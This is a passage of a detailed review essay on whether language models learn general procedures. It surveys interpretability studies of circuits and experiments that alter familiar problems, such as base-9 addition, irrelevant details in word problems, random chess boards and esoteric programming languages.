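There is also some evidence that practice on such problems improves reasoning on other tasks. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) cites work in which training on GSM-Infinite had this effect. That would be hard to explain if, as Davis argued, such artificial problems had almost nothing to do with real ones. In the paper's own experiment, pretrained models ran extra loops of computation before answering. The loops helped most on problems with six or eight operations, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that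 deeper networks do better on longer chains.

None of this tests whether larger models plan. GSM-Infinite scores only final answers, even though its generator records the dependencies a program would need to check every step. Researchers could use those records to change where the question appears in each problem and count the unnecessary steps, as Puduppully and colleagues did with their small models.

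## What procedures have been found inside trained models?

A model's test scores and written reasoning steps give only indirect evidence of how it solves a problem. Some researchers look inside trained networks for circuits, which are groups of connected units that do one job. A circuit's procedure is more general if it handles more kinds of new input correctly. To confirm that the model uses a circuit, researchers alter the circuit and check that the model's answers change as expected.

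### Adding on a circle

Power and colleagues trained a small network on half the table for division modulo 97. It got almost every training example right in under 1,000 steps, but needed nearly a million to do as well on the other half, where it improved very little before step 100,000. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking". When they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers lay around a ring.

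Nanda, Chan and colleagues explained the ring in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113, then worked out from its weights and activations how it solved the rest. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

For a smaller example, to add 7 and 8 on a 12-hour clock, the network would start from the cosine and sine of each hour's angle.

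| Hour | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 210° | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 240° | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = (−0.87 × −0.5) − (−0.5 × −0.87) = 0

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (−0.5 × −0.5) + (−0.87 × −0.87) ≈ 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or three o'clock. This is correct, since 7 + 8 = 15, which is 3 on this clock. The network doesn't have to subtract 12, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

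To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score of cos(a + b − c). The right answer, 3, scores 1, while 2 and 4 each score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, which leaves almost no margin. The network therefore uses five circles that turn at different speeds and adds up the scores. Suppose a second clock moves its hand 150° for each hour instead of 30°. On that clock, 2 and 4 score −0.87, so their totals over both clocks are zero. The right answer totals 2, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 1 and 5, each total 1.

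Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. They replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with the formulas they had inferred, which raised the penalty by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Their account also implies that the output depends on just ten combinations of neuron activations, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Keeping only those ten halved the penalty, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (ln 113, or about 4.73).

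This is probably the clearest case of a procedure found inside a trained network. The procedure covers every pair of numbers, and the interventions had the predicted effects. Its range is still very narrow, because the network can add only two numbers, and only modulo 113.

The same analysis showed when the procedure formed. In its first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training sums. The circuit then developed until about pass 9,400, while performance on held-out sums stayed poor. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost its memorised answers and started getting new sums right. A model can therefore develop much of a procedure before its test scores improve.

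Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights and so favours the circuit, which can fit the data with smaller weights than the memorised table needs. Their networks generalised late only with weight decay or some other pressure towards simple solutions. However, Power and colleagues turned weight decay off in their million-step run, so it can't be the only possible cause.

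### Combining two facts

Much everyday reasoning uses one fact to look up another. If Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues tested whether small transformers could learn to do this without writing down the intermediate name, here Michelle.

In one experiment, researchers invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 random facts about them. The training data stated every fact, but its two-step questions used only 95% of them. After about 14,000 training steps, the model fitted the training data but could answer at most 9.2% of new two-step questions about that 95%. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them. But it never learned to answer two-step questions about the other 5% of facts, even after two million training steps.

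The researchers found out why by swapping activations between questions and checking whether the answer changed. The lower layers looked up the first fact to get the name linking the two facts, and the upper layers used that name to look up the second. The model therefore needed a second copy of each fact in its upper layers. For a fact that never came second in a training question, storing that copy would not have improved the model's answers during training.

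The model succeeded at a different task, comparing two entities on an attribute such as age. It could answer new comparison questions even about facts that had appeared in training only on their own. It looked up both ages at the same time in the lower layers and compared them in the upper layers, so it needed to store each fact only once.

The amount of storage needed may also explain why the models eventually stopped memorising. In one version of the two-step experiment, the training data contained about 273,600 two-step answers. Memorising those as well as the single facts would require storing about 313,600 items, while the two-step circuit needs at most 80,000. Wang and colleagues found that the models improved on new questions sooner when the training data had more two-step answers per fact. Adding more facts while keeping that ratio the same made no difference.

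In a harder comparison task, the model was not given some entities' ages, only comparisons between those entities and others. It then correctly answered 99.3% of questions comparing two entities whose ages it had never seen. It had inferred most of the missing ages, although nothing in training required it to. As with the dependencies in iGSM, the extra information was probably useful for prediction, since a few ages can account for many comparisons.

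Both circuits that Wang and colleagues found are procedures that handle unseen questions, and intervening on them changed the answers. But the two-step circuit works only for facts that training has already used as the second step. A person who has just learned a friend's birthday can use it in a two-step question without that kind of practice.

### Does sharing weights between layers help?

If the problem is that upper layers lack a copy of some facts, one remedy is to make all layers use the same weights. Wang and colleagues found that a version of this remedy improved results on facts that had appeared only on their own in training. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined such models more closely and then taught them 2,000 new facts.

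The trained models could often use a new fact immediately as the first step of a two-step question. When the new fact was the second step, they found the correct intermediate name but not the final answer. To answer correctly, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts. Sharing weights therefore helped, but it did not give the models a rule they could apply to every fact they learned.

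He and colleagues also trained a model whose scores rose late, as in grokking, but apparently without the expected circuit. They looked for the middle name with the logit lens, which converts activations partway through the network directly into predicted tokens. The right name didn't appear, even when the model answered correctly. After learning the new facts, the model could not combine them with old ones.

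The logit lens alone would be weak evidence that the name was missing. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) found that models can represent an intermediate result in a form the logit lens can't detect. The failure on new facts is stronger evidence that the model worked differently. It also shows that two models with similar test scores can differ in what they can learn next.

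### Predicting when pattern matching will work

Chang and colleagues define pattern matching precisely and use the definition to predict which new questions a model will answer correctly. Suppose the training data gives the same birth year and profession for "Barack's wife" and "Sasha's mother". A learner could infer that the two phrases are interchangeable. If it then reads that Barack's wife was born in Chicago, it can conclude that Sasha's mother was too, even though that fact isn't in the data. Birth year and profession are two supporting contexts for the substitution.

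A learner that relies only on such substitutions can answer a new question if a chain of them leads back to a question in the training data. Chang and colleagues tested this with made-up two-step tasks. Random tables determined each step, so the model could not use any other regularity, such as the fact that 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3.

The number of supporting contexts predicted success well. Models learned to answer questions with many supporting contexts much sooner than those with few. On questions that no chain of substitutions could reach, accuracy stayed at the chance level of about 2%, however long training continued. One supporting context was enough in theory, but the models usually needed more.

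The researchers also proved how much data such a learner needs. For a two-step task with n possible tokens, the number of training examples must grow roughly as n^c, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

and k is the number of supporting contexts the learner requires. This gives c = 2 for one context and 2.25 for two. In experiments, c was about 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens meant that the model needed nearly five times as many examples. The number of possible questions grows eightfold, so the model needs a shrinking share of them, but still a great many. Making the model about 20 times larger hardly changed c.

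Models needed less data when they wrote out their reasoning. In a three-step task, writing out the intermediate results lowered c from 2.58 to 1.76. This fits the experiments with equations and path-star graphs.

Models had much more trouble when one token affected the answer both directly and through the intermediate result. They failed to generalise fully even when the training data included most of the possible questions. With extremely long training, one model reached 96%, but it had formed a separate version of each intermediate result for each value of that token. Writing out the steps helped only partly.

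These circuits are between a template and a general procedure. They produce right answers to unseen questions, and Chang and colleagues confirmed by swapping activations that the models used the shared representations. But the training data strictly limits the circuits' range, though only for learners that have no other information to rely on. In the school problem, the number of messenger backpacks also affects the answer by several routes, and the iGSM models could solve such problems, perhaps because addition works the same way every time.

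### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also make very accurate predictions without learning the law that produced its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. The input contained only the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. For new solar systems, the model's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

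The researchers tested whether the model had learned only the shapes of orbits, which Johannes Kepler described, or something like Isaac Newton's law of gravity, which explains those shapes and also applies to other problems. They trained the model a little further on small sets of examples for new tasks and looked at how it extended them to new cases. If the model had organised its knowledge around masses, relative positions and velocities, its answers should depend on those quantities. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different physical situations and different answers for similar ones.

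In one test, they trained the model to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples. Its predictions were poor. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions on each of five samples. The program found a different formula each time. In the examples below, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

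| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Model, second sample | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Model, fourth sample | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Model, fifth sample | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The same method recovered Newton's law every time when the researchers applied it to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

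The five odd formulas are better evidence that the transformer had no consistent law of gravity it could carry over to the new task than that it contained five different laws. A program that has to fit a formula to inaccurate predictions will produce something strange, and probably something different for each sample. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello models, which often reconstructed a wrong board that still had the right legal moves.

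Predicting these orbits didn't require Newton's law. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed an ellipse, and a model could predict its next positions by fitting an ellipse to the earlier ones. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that transformers could learn to do this after some changes to the training.

Liu and colleagues traced part of the original failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and giving each bin its own token. At the start of training, the model represented neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones. Even after training, its representation of a circular orbit was a blurred cloud of points, which would have made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise to the training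 inputs so that small errors would not build up.

What the models learned then depended on how many earlier positions they could use. With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, and with only two, the reverse was true. The models with more positions made better predictions, even though they were the ones that resembled Kepler.

The result for two positions is less surprising than it sounds, because a planet's next position differs from a straight-line continuation of its last two by an amount roughly proportional to the force. An accurate model therefore has to calculate something close to the force. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did not alter the activations. Still, their experiments suggest that the training set-up can determine which of several workable procedures a network learns. One of these procedures,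 fitting ellipses, would not help in working out the path of a rocket with its engine running.

### A bag of heuristics for arithmetic

Circuits are harder to isolate in general-purpose language models because these models were not built for one task. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four of them, with 6 billion to 70 billion weights, answered short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68 without written steps. They gave each model one problem, replaced some of its activations with those from a second problem, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama3-8B, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of its performance on these problems.

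Within those parts, about 200 neurons per layer did most of the computation, and many responded to simple patterns. One became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of all the numbers in that range. If another raised the probability of numbers ending in 8, the two together would make 158, 168 and 178 the most likely answers, and a few more neurons could single out 158. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". Removing the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy more on problems that fitted its pattern than on other problems.

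They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. They may overstate the contrast with an algorithm a little, because the modular addition network also adds up several partial scores, none of which would be enough alone. But its scores come from one formula that works equally well for every pair of numbers, while the heuristics are separate rules with gaps and overlaps. The classification was also fairly loose, since a neuron counted as following a heuristic if 60% of the relevant sums matched.

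The bag of heuristics still counts as a procedure for short numbers. The tests on Llama3-8B covered only numbers up to 1,000, each of which is a single token in that model. A rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help add two 12-digit numbers, whereas carrying digits works at any length. Models can carry digits in their written reasoning, which this experiment didn't allow.

### Tracing circuits in Claude

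Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model from about 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They used the copy to map how features affected one another as it produced an answer, then tested the map by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

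To add 36 and 59, the model followed two paths at once. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which differed from what the researchers had seen in its activations. The model also reused the feature for adding 6 and 9 in quite different settings, including text with no explicit sum, such as a journal citation where the year depends on the volume number.

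The researchers found a two-step circuit when they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The table shows what happened when the researchers interfered with this circuit.

| Change to the activations | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "Dallas" | Another state's capital |
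| Suppress "say a capital" | Something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

These results are good evidence that the model found the state and then its capital. It also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which is closer to a memorised association.

The Texas example is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that their two-step circuit failed on facts that training had never used in the second step. The capital of Texas is a very common fact, and the training text probably used it in many multi-step contexts. A fact that the model had read only once or twice would better test the circuit's range. Lindsey and colleagues could replace Texas with places that aren't US states, but this sometimes took a stronger intervention, which suggests that those places fitted the circuit less well.

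The researchers also found evidence of planning. When the model wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the new line. Changing those features there affected the last word, but changing them elsewhere had no effect. They found such features in only about half of the poems they studied.

Some circuits also work across languages. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the software developer Simon Willison highlighted the finding that a model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, which he said hinted at "an intriguing level of generalization". Working in a new language is a harder test of a procedure than working on longer problems in the same notation, although this model had trained on all three languages.

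Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as a biased sample. The cases show that a large model can contain reusable multi-step circuits, but not how much of its reasoning relies on them.

### Which training texts affect an answer?

Researchers can also look for procedures by asking which training documents made an answer more likely. They could test this by removing each document in turn and retraining the model, but doing so for millions of documents would take far too much computation. Influence estimates instead use gradients to approximate the effect of removing a document. Roughly, a document has a positive influence on an answer if further training on it would make that answer more likely.

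In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues estimated how much documents from 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They compared factual questions with simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line. Each factual question tended to depend on its own set of documents, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For the mathematical problems, the most influential documents usually did not contain the answer. The same documents tended to influence many problems of the same type, and they often showed a method, such as a formula or a piece of code.

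This suggests that the models had learned methods from examples rather than simply retrieving answers. The sample was only a small part of the pretraining text, so some answers may have appeared elsewhere, but the answers to the factual questions did turn up in that same sample. The main limit is that the shared influence was among problems of one type, so a document that helps with slopes may not help with a logic puzzle. The estimates also can't show whether the resulting circuit is a single formula or a collection of heuristics.

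### What reinforcement learning changed in tic-tac-toe

Most of these experiments studied pretrained models or small networks trained from scratch. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) examined what reinforcement learning changes inside a model. Nagar and Tan trained three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights to play tic-tac-toe, which has so few positions that a program can find the best move in every one.

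After training, the models chose a best move 27% to 76% of the time, compared with 0.4% to 8% for the original models given the same answer format. But probes detected almost no change in what information was present. They recovered whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed perfectly both before and after training. They recovered strategic facts, such as whether a player had to block, only partly before training and no better afterwards. Training did change how prominent some of this information was in the middle layers.

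Nagar and Tan conclude that the models became better at using what was already explicit in the prompt and did not develop new strategic concepts. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. A model can improve by connecting information it already has to its choice of move, and that connection might itself be a new procedure. Their probes also read the activations at the end of the prompt, so they would have missed anything the model worked out in its written reasoning.

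They did find where the decision affected the output. They took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied the model's activations from one board to the other at the point where it gave its answer. In layer 25 of 28, this switched the model to the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Copying them in three earlier layers had no effect. The late activations therefore carried the chosen move, but the experiment didn't show how the model had chosen it.

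The games give some idea of how widely the learned method applied. The models did about equally well when the researchers kept all rotations and reflections of the test boards out of training, so they weren't just recalling mirror images. Yet they chose corresponding moves on a board and its mirror image only about 57% of the time. Some of that disagreement is harmless, because many boards have several equally good moves. The format of the board mattered more, with the best model's accuracy falling from 73% to 44% when the prompt showed the board as a grid of characters instead of describing it in words.

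## What happens when familiar problems are changed?

Researchers have traced only a few of the circuits in large models, so they also test models' behavior by altering problems the models can already solve. A model that has learned a procedure should still solve a problem after any change that leaves the method the same. If a model's accuracy drops sharply after a small change, the model may have been relying on something narrower than a procedure.

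A drop can have other causes, though. The change may make the problem harder, for example by adding steps where a model can make mistakes. The new wording may be ambiguous, or the model may misunderstand the new rule. A longer answer may exceed the output limit. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), seven open models had to decide whether a list of logical conditions could all be true at once. One model, Phi4-reasoning-plus, often hit the output limit before giving a readable answer, even on problems of moderate size.

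High scores can mislead too. In the same test, a model could do well by nearly always answering yes, so the researchers also asked it for values that made all the conditions true. A model may also do well on an altered problem because its training text contained the altered version.

### Addition in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. For example, it posed two-digit addition in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 46 and 37, a solver adds 6 and 7 to get thirteen, which is one nine with 4 left over, then writes the 4 and carries the 1. The answer is 84 instead of 83, but the method is the same as in ordinary addition.

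The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on five of the tasks when it wrote out its reasoning.

| Task | Change | Usual rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a Python program does | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
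| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule reversed | 100% | 61.0% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

GPT-4 did little better on the chess task with the pieces swapped than the 50% that guessing would score. Yet it usually interpreted the new rules correctly. It always identified where the swapped pieces stood, and 90% of the time it correctly gave the number that follows a given one in base 9.

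The results for other bases suggest that familiarity mattered. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 scored 82% in base 8 and 63% in base 16, both of which programmers often use, but only 23% in base 9 and 38% in base 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10, so difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why GPT-4 did worse in them.

GPT-4 was doing more than recalling sums, though. When the researchers added 16 worked examples to the prompt, the model's accuracy in base 9 rose from 39% to 88%. Sixteen examples cannot supply the answers to thousands of sums, so GPT-4 must have had much of the procedure already, even if it did not use that procedure reliably without help. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

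Nobody seems to have published the same tests on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence is *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), which gave two models trained by reinforcement learning problems whose rules contradicted what they had learned. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with 7 billion weights and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with 3 billion. The weakness therefore persisted after GPT-4, at least in small models.

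### New numbers and useless details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made smaller changes to school word problems. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They then made some versions harder by adding conditions. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which changes the answer to $24. An even harder version also takes 25% off any bill over $10, which changes the answer to $18.

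In another variant, the researchers added a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Useless detail |
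|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models probably match patterns instead of reasoning formally. The results for new names and numbers give little support to that conclusion. GPT-4o was unaffected, and even the weaker models lost only a few points. Desi Ivanova and colleagues also objected to the statistical test behind these results, because it treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact, although those questions are only a sample. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically significant once that sampling uncertainty is included.

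The original GSM8K questions may have leaked into the models' training data, but *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) found little sign of this. Most models scored about the same after the researchers changed a number in each question. The models had more trouble when they had to use the answer to one question to solve a second. In one pair, the answer to a question about unicorns is 6, which is then used as the volume of Peter's locker in cubic inches. Peter's locker is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

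A model that solves 90% of each kind of question should solve about 81% of the pairs. GPT-4o fell short of its expected score by 1.1 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini by 14.2. The shortfall was 4.9 points for the Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights and 27.5 for the one with 8 billion. Hosseini and colleagues traced the shortfalls to distraction by the extra text and to mistakes on the second question. Both problems were much smaller in the larger models.

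Useless details lowered scores more, and they affected every model. Some of this may be due to ambiguity. One question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. A reader might well assume the donation matters, because people seldom mention such things for no reason. But ambiguity doesn't explain all the mistakes. In another problem, o1-preview had the current price of every item and still applied a 10% discount, because the question mentioned that prices had been lower last year. Seeing eight solved versions of the same question without the useless detail helped some models a lot, but Llama3-8B did no better.

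No one seems to have published a rerun on newer models. The trend in the table suggests they would do better, since o1-preview lost much less accuracy than GPT-4o, but it's unclear whether the weakness is gone.

### Multiplication, puzzles and long procedures

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues studied multiplication by drawing each calculation as a graph of small steps. For 47 × 36, these include 7 × 6 = 42 and, near the end, 282 + 1,410 = 1,692. According to a summary by Mirzadeh and colleagues, complete fragments of these graphs appeared in the training data much more often for correct answers than for wrong ones. This suggests that the models were combining calculations they had already seen. But this is only a correlation, and a model that has learned a general procedure can use memorised pieces too. A model without the procedure should have trouble combining familiar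 pieces in new ways.

In 2025, researchers disagreed about how to test this fairly. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could fail even when the prompt gave them the full solution procedure.

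Critics replied that some answers were too long for the models' output limits. Moving n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 10 discs take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767. A model could know the procedure and still not have room to write out every move. Critics also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Panda and colleagues add that a follow-up study found that results varied widely with the task's design and complexity. These are good reasons not to blame every failure on reasoning, but they would not excuse failures on solvable puzzles with short answers.

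*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) argued from experiments on small models that written reasoning stops working when problems differ from the training data. Critics objected that the models were tiny. That is a good reason to be cautious about extending the result to larger models, but the same caution applies to the iGSM experiments, so size alone can't justify accepting one result and dismissing the other.

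Panda and colleagues designed a simpler test, in which models only had to follow a given method. They gave models two numbers and a list of arithmetic steps, such as "S₃ = S₁ + S₂" and "S₄ = S₃ − S₂", and asked for the last value. The researchers tested 15 open models, including gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, which has 1.1 trillion weights. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95.

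Part of the decline came from responses with no readable answer, which made up 29% of the failures at 5 steps and 43% at 95. Without those responses, accuracy would still have fallen from roughly 70% to 30%. The numbers also grew very large in some problems, especially those with multiplication, where results could pass 10^190. But accuracy still fell from 59.6% to 33.6% when every value stayed below 100.

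Small errors that add up over a long list explain only part of the pattern. A steady error rate of 1.7% per step would give 20% accuracy at 95 steps and about 92% at 5, but the tested models did worse than that on short problems. They were also losing track of where they were, as well as making arithmetic slips. Using the wrong value or skipping a step accounted for 22.5% of first errors on the shortest lists and 36.3% on the longest. Accuracy also fell by about 24 points when steps could use values from as many as seven steps back instead of only the latest one.

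The test also provides the most relevant recent evidence on multiplication. Accuracy was about 35 percentage points lower on multiplication and division than on addition and subtraction, partly because the numbers were enormous. The researchers didn't test the leading commercial models, and none of the models they tested could use a calculator or run code.

### Unfamiliar chess positions

In chess, researchers can estimate how familiar a position is without seeing a model's training data. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker made three sets of 500 positions for *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026). The first set came from well-known openings that had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of expert games. For the second, a program played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position found in the database. For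 the third, it placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, producing positions that would almost never arise in a game.

The models had to suggest the best move. The table shows how often two of the newer ones suggested an illegal move at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Model | Well-known positions | After random moves | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
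| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning suggested illegal moves on at least 70% of the random boards. Their legal moves on those boards were, on average, no better than random ones. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network built for chess, suggested no illegal moves.

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence of a failure to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position. The argument is strong, but the rules may be harder to apply on random boards. A player in check can't make most ordinary-looking moves, and on the random boards the player to move could start in check. The researchers did not match the positions for the number of legal moves.

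They also counted badly formatted answers as illegal. These made up 14.4% of Claude's answers, or nearly half of its illegal moves. For Gemini the figure was only 0.5%, so formatting can't explain the overall pattern. The pattern also held when the researchers scored the moves in a second notation.

Written reasoning made a large difference. The researchers scored each move by how much it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as 1,000. When GPT-5 went from minimal to moderate reasoning, its average loss fell from about 51 to 12 on well-known positions and from about 846 to 299 on random boards. A loss of 299 is still roughly equivalent to giving away a bishop or a knight every move.

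Pleiss and colleagues suggest that written reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised, because the loss fell by a larger percentage on familiar positions even though GPT-5 wrote about five times as much for the random boards. This seems doubtful, because the absolute improvement was far larger on the random boards, where memorised positions should help least. The percentages differ so much partly because GPT-5 made few mistakes on familiar positions to begin with.

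The researchers collected GPT-5's answers in autumn 2025 and Claude's and Gemini's in March 2026. GPT-5 was the only model they tested above its lowest reasoning level, so the results don't show how well Claude and Gemini would have done with more reasoning.

### The same problem in code and in plain language

Changing a problem's notation tests whether a model can recognise a familiar method in a new form. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses planning problems in which some steps can happen at the same time. If boiling eggs takes ten minutes, chopping vegetables takes five, and mixing them takes two, a cook can finish a salad in 12 minutes by chopping while the eggs boil. The researchers wrote each problem in plain language, as a graph of which steps come before which, and as a Python program with its inputs. The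 same method solves all three versions, by finding which chain of steps that must happen in order takes the most time.

Researchers trained models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Olmo 2 families, with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, on one version of the problems (graphs, code or plain language) and tested them on all three. Training on graphs or code often produced high scores on the same version but did not reliably improve performance in plain language. The larger of these models showed the same pattern.

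Yet something useful did carry over from graphs to plain language. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights solved 78.2% of the plain-language problems, as many as GPT-4o, after 40 rounds of reinforcement learning on graphs and then 40 on plain language. With all 80 rounds on plain language, it solved 69.8%. With plain language first and graphs second, it solved only 43.1%, perhaps because training on graphs last made it worse at handling plain language.

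The graph training must have taught the small model something that helped with plain language, but the model needed practice in the new form before it could use what it had learned. Lin and colleagues did not experiment on larger models because those already did reasonably well on the task without extra training, so their results are a poor guide to how today's largest models handle a change of notation.

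### Programming in strange languages

Programming languages allow a more drastic change of notation. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, tested models on two languages that few people use. One was Brainfuck, which has only eight commands and stores numbers in a row of cells. To print the letter K, a program has to build its code number, 75, as in this example:

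`++++++++[>+++++++++<-]>+++.`

The first eight plus signs put 8 in one cell. The loop adds 9 to the next cell eight times, making 72. Three more plus signs make 75, and the full stop prints the letter. The other language, Befunge, lays out its commands on a grid, and the program can run through them in any direction.

Even when the prompts explained the rules and included examples, GPT-4o, two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 Coder models never sorted five items in the programming language Brainfuck, and OpenAI's o1 did so only 1% of the time. On copying five characters, o1 scored 95% and the others at most 9%. In Befunge, another programming language, most of the models could print two-letter words after seeing ten examples, but they almost never produced a working program for Fibonacci numbers or factorials. All these tasks are easy for the models in Python.

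Han and colleagues argue that the models' reasoning is hard to separate from their knowledge. A model trained to predict Python code can learn to sort by learning how Python sorting programs look, so its skill is tied to that notation. They propose training models to reason by reinforcement learning from the start and keeping knowledge in a separate memory. They accept that learning ordinary language this way from scratch would be infeasible, so they suggest starting with artificial tasks that use few symbols. To support the proposal, they report an experiment with the board game Go in which learning from human games first limited what a program could later learn by reinforcement learning. Go is a favourable case, because a program can play endless games and each one has a clear winner.

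At first, newer models seemed to have the same trouble. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems and tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of five strange languages, even with the documentation and up to five rounds of feedback from running its code.

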